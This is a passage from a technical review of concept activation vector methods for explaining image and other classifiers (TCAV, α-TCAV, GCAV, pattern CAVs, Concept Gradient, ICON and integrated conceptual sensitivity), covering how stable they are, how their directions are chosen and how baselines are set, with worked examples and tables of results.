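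The experiments broadly agree, but the rate depends on how one computes the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form A/N + B to their results, where B is a floor that more pictures don't remove. This table gives the values of their curves for three texture concepts at one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier:

| How the CAV is computed | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
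|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of averages comes fairly close, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, hardly improves. Its training procedure may add randomness that extra pictures would not remove.

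### Why the score can stay unstable

As N grew, the CAV became more stable, but in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings the variance of the TCAV score levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Suppose an image's sensitivity would be exactly zero if the CAV came from unlimited random pictures. With a finite number, the estimate falls slightly above or below zero. More pictures might shrink the typical error from 0.1 to 0.001, but the sign is still as likely to be positive as negative, and the TCAV score uses only the sign.

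These random sign changes don't average out across the class, because every image shares the same CAV. Suppose 50% of the zebra images have clearly positive sensitivities, 30% have clearly negative ones, and 20% are borderline with similar gradients. The borderline images change sign together, so the score is either 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the CAV.

Few images will have a sensitivity of exactly zero. For any other image, the sign of the sensitivity eventually settles as the number of random pictures, N, grows, but N may have to be very large. If the true sensitivity is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.1 at N = 100, reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 40,000 random pictures.

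The effect of chance differs between experiments. With logistic regression, the fitted lower limit on the score's variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the ResNet-50 textures and 0.15 at one layer of a language model. With a support vector machine, it is about 0.23 for the concept "female" in the income model.

For a stable direction, which is useful for steering a model by adding the CAV to its activations, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of averages and as many random pictures as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent and equally variable, averaging s scores divides the variance by s.

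Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept pictures. Using more pictures generally made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, but the effect on the score was less predictable. A larger set can still represent the concept badly, and a stable score can be wrong. They didn't try to establish which version of the method is most accurate.

### Replacing the hard vote

The instability comes from treating each image as a yes-or-no vote. In their α-TCAV method, Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote with a number between 0 and 1:

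vote = Φ(αS)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity of zero counts as 1/2. The parameter α sets how sharp the transition is. As α grows, the votes approach those of ordinary TCAV, and as α shrinks to zero, every vote approaches 1/2.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of α. Let τ be the standard error of an image's sensitivity, which is how much the sensitivity would vary if the CAV were retrained on new pictures. The analyst estimates τ separately for each image.

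The value α† equals 1/τ, which makes the vote Φ(S/τ). If the estimation error is normal and all true sensitivities are equally plausible beforehand, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The true sensitivity is the one along the CAV that unlimited examples would give. The vote is not the probability that the concept matters, because even a tiny positive sensitivity gets a vote near 1 if the estimate is precise enough.

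The value α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)) gives the same expected score as averaging s ordinary TCAV runs, but needs only one CAV, trained on all the pictures.

The four sensitivities from the earlier worked example were 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and 2.0. Suppose that τ is 0.2 for every image and s is 5:

| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | Vote with α† | Vote with α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
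| −0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the second sensitivity changes from 0.1 to −0.02, the ordinary score drops to 0.50. The α† score drops only to 0.65, and the α* score to 0.68.

Smoothing reduces the coin-flip problem but doesn't remove it. For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, the ordinary vote has a variance of 1/4 at any sample size, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. With α†, the vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. This variance doesn't fall with more pictures either, because α† becomes sharper as the estimate improves. Averaging five ordinary runs reduces the variance to 0.05, and the matching α* gives about 0.03.

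Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten visual attributes as concepts and ten bird classes. They trained three versions of the network and redrew the CAV's training pictures 250 times in each setting. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with α*, which closely matched the average of five runs. The rankings of concepts barely changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence one can have in a score.

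The choice of reference pictures had a larger effect. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV built from all the pictures pooled may partly reflect species. Schnoor and colleagues also built a balanced reference CAV, which compares birds with and without the attribute within each species. The two reference CAVs could give considerably different shares of positive sensitivities for the same attribute and class. α† agreed best with the pooled reference and α* was generally more robust against the balanced one, but no choice of α can correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction.

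### One large run or several small ones?

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide a fixed number of pictures among several runs, because each run then has fewer pictures and a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and smoothing the votes.

Their formulas show that dividing the pictures among smaller runs helps ordinary TCAV with borderline images but makes the results for clearer ones less accurate and less stable. For an image whose true sensitivity is zero, the vote from one large run has a variance of 0.25, and averaging five smaller runs reduces this to 0.05. For an image whose true sensitivity is twice the standard error of the large run, the large run gives a positive vote about 98% of the time, with a variance of 0.022. Each smaller run gives a positive vote only 81% of the time, and the average of five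 has a variance of 0.030.

### When layers disagree

A TCAV score also depends on which layer the analyst chooses, even if the CAV at each layer is perfectly stable. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports scores across the layers of three image classifiers, computed with 50 pictures per concept and ten random sets. GoogleNet's scores for the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between layers. At one layer, "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" all scored high, so an analyst who looked only at that layer might conclude that dots help the model recognize zebras.

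Their remedy, the Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), combines a concept's CAVs from all the layers. The layers have different numbers of neurons, so a small network for each layer first compresses its CAVs to a common length. Another network learns to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together and to keep them apart from CAVs trained on random pictures. A third network merges the resulting vectors into one. For each layer, He and colleagues then translate this vector back into the layer's activation space and compute the TCAV score there as usual.

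The scores for zebras became more consistent. The table gives the standard deviation between layers before and after:

| Concept | GoogleNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.218 → 0.019 | 0.063 → 0.046 | 0.130 → 0.021 |
| Striped | 0.185 → 0.042 | 0.073 → 0.050 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| Zigzagged | 0.232 → 0.027 | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.095 → 0.031 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training the merging network directly penalises differences in TCAV scores between layers. Smaller differences therefore don't show that the new scores are more accurate. Scores may also differ between layers for good reason, since each describes a different part of the network's computation. If a network uses stripes in an early layer and has turned them into a "zebra-like" feature by a later one, forcing the scores to agree would hide this change.

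He and colleagues also report that people can deliberately manipulate TCAV scores, and that GCAV reduced the effect in one test without eliminating it.

The average scores are another reason for caution. With GCAV, "striped" and "zigzagged" both average 0.597 for zebras on ResNet50V2, and on MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" averages slightly higher than "striped", at 0.628 against 0.600.

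## What does the gradient mean when concepts overlap or are not linear?

Unlike a pixel, a concept is hard to change on its own. Many changes to an activation make it more striped, and some also make it brighter or more horse-like. The class score can change at a different rate for each, so a derivative with respect to "striped" depends on what is held fixed. TCAV holds everything perpendicular to the CAV fixed. This can give misleading scores if the CAV points in the wrong direction, if no single direction fits the concept, or if two concepts overlap.

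### Detecting stripes and adding stripes

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (c + n, n), where c is the amount of stripes and n is an unrelated quantity such as brightness. The best linear classifier for stripes has weights (1, −1), because (c + n) − n = c. But adding stripes to a picture without changing its brightness raises only the first neuron's activation, so the activation vector moves along (1, 0).

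If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2), the two directions give opposite signs:

(1, 2) · (1, −1) = −1

(1, 2) · (1, 0) = 1

Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change the signs. If every zebra photograph has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0 with the classifier's direction and 1 with the other.

Writing the logit in terms of c and n shows why. Up to a constant, it is (c + n) + 2n = c + 3n, so an extra unit of stripes raises it by 1 if brightness stays fixed. A step of (1, −1) raises c by 2, which adds 2 to the logit, but it also lowers n by 1, which subtracts 3. The net change is −1, and it is negative only because brightness falls.

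Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, describe the same problem for linear models in general. They divide the data into a signal and a distractor, and show that a model's weights mainly cancel the distractor. If the distractor changes direction, the weights change too, even if the signal stays the same.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply this idea to CAVs. They call the classifier's weight vector a filter and propose using a pattern instead. A filter predicts the concept label t from the activations, while a pattern predicts each neuron's activation from the label:

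pattern = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes-or-no labels, the pattern points in the same direction as the difference between the two sets' average activations. If brightness has the same average in both sets, it cancels out and the difference points along (1, 0). The classifier's vector turned away from (1, 0) because the classifier corrects for noisy neurons, which a difference of averages does not do.

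### Does the pattern work better?

Pahde and colleagues compared activations for pairs of pictures with and without a concept to find the concept's true direction. They made the pairs by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing one body part of computer-generated birds. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was. The filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. They therefore recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present and patterns for measuring its effect.

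They also tested TCAV scores on the synthetic birds. Each of the ten classes was defined by a single part, such as the wings or beak, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. The researchers measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the distance reached its maximum of 0.5 with pattern CAVs but not with filter CAVs. For ResNet18, it reached the maximum with every kind of CAV. This measure ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though 0 would mean that the defining part never raises the logit.

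A more practical test is to use the CAV to remove an unwanted concept. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp, then measured how much of the pixel attribution still fell on the timestamp. In VGG16 the share dropped from 62% to 26% with a pattern CAV, but only to 54–60% with filter CAVs. In the other two networks, even the pattern CAV reduced it by at most three percentage points, so a better direction didn't always solve the problem.

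### One setting can reverse the sign

Filters and patterns can point in the same or nearly the same direction. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of computing a CAV. One of them, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all the activations from the average of the concept activations. When the concept and non-concept sets are the same size, this gives exactly half the pattern, so the two are identical after scaling to length 1. Ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty λ on large weights, approaches the pattern's direction as λ grows.

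The two-neuron example shows how much this penalty can matter. If c and n are independent and n has variance V, ridge regression gives a vector in the direction

(1, −V/(V + λ))

when λ is on the same scale as the variance. With no penalty this is the filter (1, −1), and with a very large penalty it approaches the pattern (1, 0). For the gradient (1, 2), the sensitivity is negative if λ is smaller than V and positive if it is larger. An analyst could thus reverse the TCAV score by changing a setting that has nothing to do with the network being explained.

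The pattern ignores variation unrelated to the concept label, but it also includes anything else correlated with the label. Suppose the striped pictures are also brighter, by 0.5 on average. The difference of averages is then (1.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the gradient is 2.5 instead of 1, because the score now includes the effect of brightness.

### When no single direction fits

A CAV is the same for every picture, which only makes sense if the concept increases in the same direction throughout the layer. Suppose instead that the amount of the concept is

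q(a) = a₁² + a₂²

so that concept examples form a ring around the others. No straight line separates the two groups. If the logit is 3q, it depends on nothing but the concept, and its derivative with respect to the concept is 3 everywhere. Yet a CAV of (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 6 at the activation (1, 0) and −6 at (−1, 0). In a class with equal numbers of both, the TCAV score is 0.5, which looks like no consistent effect.

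*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed vector with the gradient of a concept function q(a), which may be nonlinear. With a single neuron, the chain rule gives the logit's rate of change with respect to the concept. If the logit rises by 6 and the concept rises by 2 per unit of activation, the logit rises by 3 per unit of the concept.

With many neurons, many different steps raise the concept by one unit. A step d does so, to first order, if ∇q · d = 1, and the shortest such step is

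d = ∇q / ‖∇q‖²

The logit changes by ∇h · d along this step, which gives the Concept Gradient:

CG = (∇h · ∇q) / ‖∇q‖²

At (1, 0) in the ring example, ∇h = (6, 0) and ∇q = (2, 0), so CG = 12/4 = 3. At (−1, 0) both gradients change sign, so CG is again 3.

For a linear concept, q(a) = w · a + b, the gradient ∇q is w at every activation. The Concept Gradient becomes (∇h · w)/‖w‖², which is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity divided by the length of w. The Concept Gradient gives the change in the logit per unit of the concept, while TCAV's sensitivity gives the change per unit of distance in activation space, so the two are equal when w has length 1.

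The units in which a layer stores a concept can change which concept appears more important. Bai and colleagues give an example where the output is y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, the concepts are x₀ and x₁, and a hidden layer stores x₀ as a hundredth of its value. The derivatives of y with respect to x₀ and x₁ are 0.1 and 1, but TCAV's sensitivities at that layer are 10 and 1, because a unit step in the neuron that stores x₀ changes x₀ by 100. This doesn't change the TCAV scores, which depend only on the signs of the sensitivities.

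The Concept Gradient (CG) still assumes that the concept changes by the shortest possible step. Any other step that raises the concept by one unit equals the shortest step plus a movement that leaves the concept unchanged, and CG sets this extra movement to zero. In the stripes-and-brightness example, the concept function is a₁ − a₂, so ∇q = (1, −1) and CG = −1/2. The derivative with brightness fixed is 1, which corresponds to the step (1, 0). CG instead uses the step (1/2, −1/2), which also adds one unit of stripes and is shorter, but makes the picture darker. CG can therefore have the wrong sign even when the concept function is perfectly accurate.

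### Scoring bird attributes

An analyst who has only labelled examples of a concept must first learn the concept function from them. Bai and colleagues copy the classifier, freeze the copy's early layers and retrain the rest to predict concepts. They unfreeze one more layer at a time, starting from the output, until accuracy on the concepts stops improving. The frozen layers produce the same activations in both models, so both gradients can be computed with respect to those activations.

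They tested the method on about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photograph they ranked the attributes by score and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30 or top 50:

| Network | TCAV, top 30 | Concept Gradient, top 30 | TCAV, top 50 | Concept Gradient, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.5% | 98.2% | 89.5% | 99.99% |
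| ResNet50 | 61.5% | 97.8% | 77.9% | 99.98% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 97.6% | 87.9% | 99.8% |

The gains for the top 30 are between 25 and 36 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives the advantage as 6%. Normalisation explains almost none of the difference. On Inception v3, the Concept Gradient gave about 98% with each of three scaling methods and with no scaling.

The test rewards a method for ranking a species' attributes highly, whether or not the network relies on them. If a network recognised cardinals only by their colour, a faithful method would give their bill shape a low score, and the test would penalise it. The results show that the Concept Gradient recovers a bird's attributes better than TCAV does, but they do not show that it recovers the attributes the network uses.

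The choice of concept model also makes a large difference. In a separate test that computed the gradients at the pixels, the top-30 result for Inception v3 was 87% when the concept model was a retrained copy of the same network. It fell to 54% with a ResNet50 concept model and 49% with VGG16. It was 58% when the concept model was an Inception v3 that started from general-purpose weights instead of the bird classifier's. That concept model still predicted attributes with 92% accuracy, which suggests that two models can make similar attribute predictions and still have very different gradients.

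Bai and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which the correct derivatives were known. The concepts were sine functions of two inputs, and the output was a weighted sum of the concepts. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the Concept Gradient and 0.0347 for the best of three CAV layers. This test is more direct evidence, although some of TCAV's error may come from its different units.

### Scoring two concepts together

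The Concept Gradient can also score several concepts at once, which changes what stays fixed. Bai and colleagues use the output y = x₀ + x₁ with the concepts

c₀ = x₀

c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁

The concepts c₀ and c₁ are nearly the same. The gradient of c₀ is (1, 0), so its score on its own is 1. The gradient of c₁ is (1, 0.1), so its score is 1.1/1.01, or about 1.09.

To score them together, we can solve for the inputs. Since x₀ = c₀ and x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀),

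y = c₀ + 10(c₁ − c₀) = −9c₀ + 10c₁

The joint scores are −9 for c₀ and 10 for c₁. Raising c₀ by 1 while c₁ stays fixed means raising x₀ by 1 and lowering x₁ by 10, so y falls by 9. When c₀ is scored alone, x₁ stays fixed, so c₁ also rises by 1 and y rises by 1. The two results are consistent because −9 + 10 = 1.

The joint scores show the effect of changing one concept with the other held constant, provided that such a change makes sense. They also give the correct formula for predicting y from both concepts. The single scores show the effect of pushing the activation along one concept's direction and letting the other concept move with it. They can also serve as a first screening, but they count the same influence twice if two concepts overlap.

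Joint scores can be very sensitive to how someone defines a concept. Changing one small sign in c₁ reverses both of them:

| Definition of c₁ | c₀ alone | c₁ alone | c₀ jointly | c₁ jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ + 0.1x₁ | 1 | 1.09 | −9 | 10 |
| x₀ − 0.1x₁ | 1 | 0.89 | 11 | −10 |

An error of this size is quite plausible when concepts are learned from a few dozen pictures. On the bird photographs, joint scoring put 31% of the labelled attributes in the top 30, barely more than the 27% expected from a random ranking. Bai and colleagues therefore prefer single scores. But the test counts every labelled attribute as important, so it penalises a method for giving little credit to attributes that add nothing beyond the others.

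If the concept gradients are perpendicular, single and joint scores are equal. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) trains CAVs with a penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular while keeping each one aligned with its concept. In a set of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men, so ordinary CAVs for the two point in nearly the same direction. Adding the "necktie" vector in an image generator therefore also adds facial hair. Perpendicular CAVs let a user change one attribute without the other. When used to explain an existing classifier, however, they may separate concepts that the network does not distinguish.

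### Dividing up the variation instead

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) handles correlated concepts without using a gradient. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. This requires a set of images labelled with all the concepts and with the outcome, such as the diagnosis.

ICON uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and finds another, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. For each pair, it then ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variation that the concepts before it didn't explain.

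Suppose a weighted sum of neurons depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Scored alone, income explains 0.6² = 36% of the sum's variation. ICON enters sex first, and since sex explains all of the variation, income gets a score of zero.

This rule favours whichever concept enters first. If sex and income contribute equally and have a correlation of 0.6, the first to enter gets 80% of the credit and the second gets 20%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should get credit for the shared part, and they chose a rule that reduces false alarms. The outcome can also receive credit, so it could get some that should go to a shortcut closely correlated with it.

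ICON scores and the unexplained share add up to 1 at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare. But this sum describes variation across a set of images, while the sum in integrated gradients describes the output for one image. A concept that hardly varies across the images gets a low ICON score even if the logit is very sensitive to it. A hidden layer's ICON scores also don't show whether the rest of the network uses the concepts. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through the layers to see whether it is still present at the logit.

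### How well does ICON separate correlated concepts?

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they knew which concepts affected the activations. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 at the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the logit, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15. The comparison somewhat favours ICON over TCAV, because the researchers defined true importance as a share of variance, which TCAV doesn't try to measure.

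Next they added a microscope-lens artefact to some of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. Networks trained with more of these pictures relied on the artefact more, and its share of the credit at the logit rose from about 0% to 43%. They then tested a network trained without the artefact, using images in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the credit in the last two layers, while a linear probe, which scores a concept by how accurately a linear model predicts it from the activations, gave it up to 12%.

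In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, ICON again stayed below 1%. Pattern CAVs gave the timestamp about 9%, and ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%. Rane and colleagues count these as false positives. They are probably right, but a network can react to an unfamiliar artefact even if it never learned to use it.

In the brain-scan experiments, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's final output mainly to sex. As a check that doesn't depend on any concept score, Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health-related concepts highly too.

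For a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to the other named concepts combined. The probe ranked employment status, sex and household income highly, but ICON scored all three near zero. A separate statistical test found that the prediction depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. It found no significant dependence on employment status, sex or income. About 22% of the variation remained unexplained, either because the list of concepts was incomplete or because the network encoded some of them nonlinearly.

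## What do integrated gradients add to TCAV?

Because of saturation, TCAV's local slope can miss a concept that produced a high class score. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds that sensitivities for single images are often unstable because gradients in very deep networks are noisy.

Integrated gradients (IG) deal with saturation in pixel attribution by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. Schrouff and colleagues do the same for concepts and call the result Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS).

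### From a slope to a contribution

Let a be an image's activation and a₀ the baseline's activation at the same layer. For a CAV v of length 1,

ICS = (a − a₀) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) · v dt

The first factor is the change in the concept coordinate u = v · a between the baseline and the image. The integral is the average conceptual sensitivity along the straight line between them. So ICS is the IG score that u would get if it were an input feature. Schrouff and colleagues take h to be the predicted probability instead of the logit, so an ICS of 0.1 means the concept's direction accounts for a rise of ten percentage points.

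In the earlier example, the zebra logit was 2u plus other terms, so a photograph with u = 3 and a badly lit one with u = 0 had the same sensitivity. If h is the logit and the baseline is at u = 0, ICS is 6 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, which is what the stripes contribute. ICS also works for the detector that fires for either stripes or a horse-like shape. If the two CAVs are perpendicular and both coordinates rise from 0 to 1, ICS is 1/2 for each concept, whereas both sensitivities are 0.

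*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the usual argument for IG, which is that the path includes the regions where the output changes substantially. The paper tests this argument because the flat part of the path also adds its gradients to the total.

To score a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over its images, which gives a score they call TCAV-ICS. They don't need to count signs, because ICS is on the same scale as the output. The average reflects the size of each contribution, but one extreme image can shift it, and positive and negative scores can cancel. TCAV-ICS also needs more computation than TCAV, with 50 to 100 gradient evaluations per image instead of one. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) likewise replaces plain gradients with IG when computing concept sensitivities.

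### What should count as "no stripes"?

ICS needs a baseline, and Schrouff and colleagues tried several:

| Baseline | How to get a₀ |
|---|---|
| Black or white image | Run the blank image through the network and record its activation |
| Maximum entropy | Search near a for an activation at which the network is as undecided as possible between the classes |
| Concept-forgetting | Subtract a fixed amount of the concept: a₀ = a − λv |
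| Concept-occluding | Move a along v until it reaches the boundary of the CAV's classifier |

The first two remove information in general, while the last two change only the concept. This difference affects what ICS measures, and solving the integral exactly, which is possible in two cases, shows how.

### A concept-forgetting baseline gives leave-one-out

With the concept-forgetting baseline, a − a₀ = λv, so the first factor in ICS is λ. Nothing but the concept coordinate changes along the path, and the average slope is the total change in h divided by λ:

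ICS = λ × [h(a) − h(a − λv)] / λ = h(a) − h(a − λv)

This is the output minus the output without the concept, which is leave-one-out. The concept-occluding baseline gives the same result with a different λ for each image. Both take little compute, since two evaluations of h replace the integral.

Integrated gradients (IG) also reintroduce the weakness of leave-one-out. With the either-or zebra detector, subtracting the stripes leaves the horse-like shape in place, which is enough to keep the output unchanged, so ICS is 0. IG assigns credit to both causes only if both change along the path.

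A fixed λ causes another problem. If the logit is 2u plus other terms, ICS on the logit is 2λ for every photograph, including the one with no visible stripes. This is the conceptual sensitivity times λ, so it no longer measures what the stripes contributed. The concept-occluding baseline avoids this because it subtracts more from an image with more of the concept. Schrouff and colleagues also warn that a small λ makes every score small and a large one makes every direction look relevant, and they leave the choice of λ to future work.

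Subtracting a concept from an activation also differs from removing it from the picture. Schrouff and colleagues reflected activations across the concept boundary and found that an input could look identical to the original yet produce the reflected activation, and that the model's prediction stayed the same.

### Squaring the cosine

The other exact solution is for the last layer of a two-class network. Let the probability be p = σ(z), where z = k · a + c is the logit and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts a logit into a probability. The nearest activation with maximum entropy has p = 0.5 and z = 0, so

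a − a₀ = zk / ‖k‖²

The concept coordinate therefore changes by z(k · v) / ‖k‖². Along the path the logit rises evenly from 0 to z, and the slope of the probability in the concept's direction averages (k · v)(p − 0.5) / z. Multiplying the two cancels z:

ICS = (k · v / ‖k‖)² × (p − 0.5)

The bracketed term is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the network's weight vector. If the cosine is 0.5 and the probability is 0.9, ICS is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

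TCAV gives a score of 1 at this layer whenever the cosine is positive, even if it is only 0.01. ICS would then be 0.00004, so a slight accidental tilt of the CAV towards the gradient no longer makes an irrelevant concept look important. But squaring the cosine also lowers the score of a relevant concept whose CAV is badly estimated. If estimation error reduces the cosine from 0.5 to 0.1, ICS falls from 0.1 to 0.004.

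### The same score for opposite directions

Replacing v with −v reverses the sign of both factors in ICS, so their product stays the same. For example, cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.1 in the last-layer formula. In TCAV, however, the same replacement would change a score of 0.9 to 0.1.

A relative CAV for stripes against dots therefore has the same ICS as one for dots against stripes. A positive ICS means the image's position on the stripes–dots axis raises the output relative to the baseline's position. To tell whether stripes or dots are responsible, an analyst also has to check the sign of (a − a₀) · v.

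The concept-forgetting baseline with a fixed λ is an exception, because reversing the CAV also moves the baseline from a − λv to a + λv. This changes the score, and if h is linear, the score changes sign.

### Why the scores don't add up

Suppose an activation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the average gradient along the way is (1, 1), so that the output rises by 2. The movement and the average gradient each have a component of 1.4 along the CAV (0.6, 0.8), so its ICS is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), both components are 0.2 and ICS is 0.04. The two scores add up to the output's rise of 2, as IG scores should.

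The two scores add up to the full rise only because their directions are perpendicular and together cover the whole space. If the second concept had the CAV (0.8, 0.6), its score would also be 1.96, and the total would be 3.92, almost twice the rise. Real CAVs usually overlap, and a handful of them covers only a small part of a layer with thousands of neurons. ICS values therefore don't generally add up to the total change, although integrated gradients attributions do. A single score can exceed the total change if another direction offsets it, but Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw an ICS above 1.

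*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes ICS as the projection of IG along the CAV. This could suggest computing an IG score for each neuron and then taking the dot product with v, which is a different calculation. In this example each neuron's IG score is 1, so the dot product is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, whereas ICS is 1.96. Unlike ICS, the dot product would also change sign if the CAV did.

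### Bars and pasted objects

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on models for which they knew whether a concept mattered. One was the bar-orientation model described earlier, for which TCAV found colour significant in two of three layers. Changing the colour of the bars in its dataset, BARS, altered the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, which confirmed that the model ignores colour. ICS for colour was close to 0, while ICS for orientation was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

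They also trained a model to recognise colour and compared the two. The measure was the model contrast score, which Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, define as

model contrast = concept's score in a model that needs it − concept's score in a model that doesn't

Schrouff and colleagues subtract the second model's highest score across its classes, which makes the test stricter for a noisy method. The ideal value for TCAV is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while for ICS larger values are better.

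TCAV's median contrast was 0 or close to 1 in all six combinations of concept and layer. In five of them, the 95% interval across resampled CAVs ran from 0 to 1. ICS medians ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 with a black baseline and from 0.34 to 0.47 with a maximum-entropy baseline, and none of the ICS intervals included 0.

Part of this comparison is unfair to TCAV. In the colour model, the orientation CAVs classified new pictures little better than chance, so a significance test would probably have rejected many of them before scoring. The test wouldn't have rejected the colour CAVs in the orientation model, because those CAVs classified perfectly even though the model didn't use colour.

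Yang and Kim's own dataset, BAM, is closer to real photographs. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, onto scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each combination of object class and scene class. They then trained two networks on the same images, one to predict the object labels and the other to predict the scene labels.

Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey reduced the scene network's accuracy to 9.8% and raised the object network's to 93.1%. Yang and Kim claim only that a dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network, not exactly how important it is to either.

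This table gives some of Schrouff and colleagues' median contrasts for their own BAM networks, which used an architecture called ResNet50. The layers conv4 and conv5 come before the last layer:

| Concept and layer | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, conv4 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dog, conv5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
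| Dog, last layer | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest, conv4 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bamboo forest, conv5 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Bamboo forest, last layer | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

At the last layer, ICS was positive for every concept tested, while TCAV's medians were mostly close to 0 or 1. ICS's advantage is less clear in earlier layers. At conv4, neither TCAV nor ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline reliably distinguished the two networks for the three objects tested.

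### How much depends on the baseline?

For "dog" at the last layer, the contrast is 15 times as large with the concept-forgetting baseline as with maximum entropy. The choice of baseline also changes the order of the concepts. "Bamboo forest" has a larger contrast than "dog" with two of the baselines and a smaller one with maximum entropy. The high values for concept-forgetting also depend on λ, which was 100 in this experiment.

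Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the model's score is near zero and the input contains no signal. A blank image doesn't always qualify. The bar-orientation model gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image 100%. With the white image as the baseline, there is almost no increase in probability to attribute for a picture of a vertical bar. Random noise images averaged 60%, but most scored near 0% or 100%.

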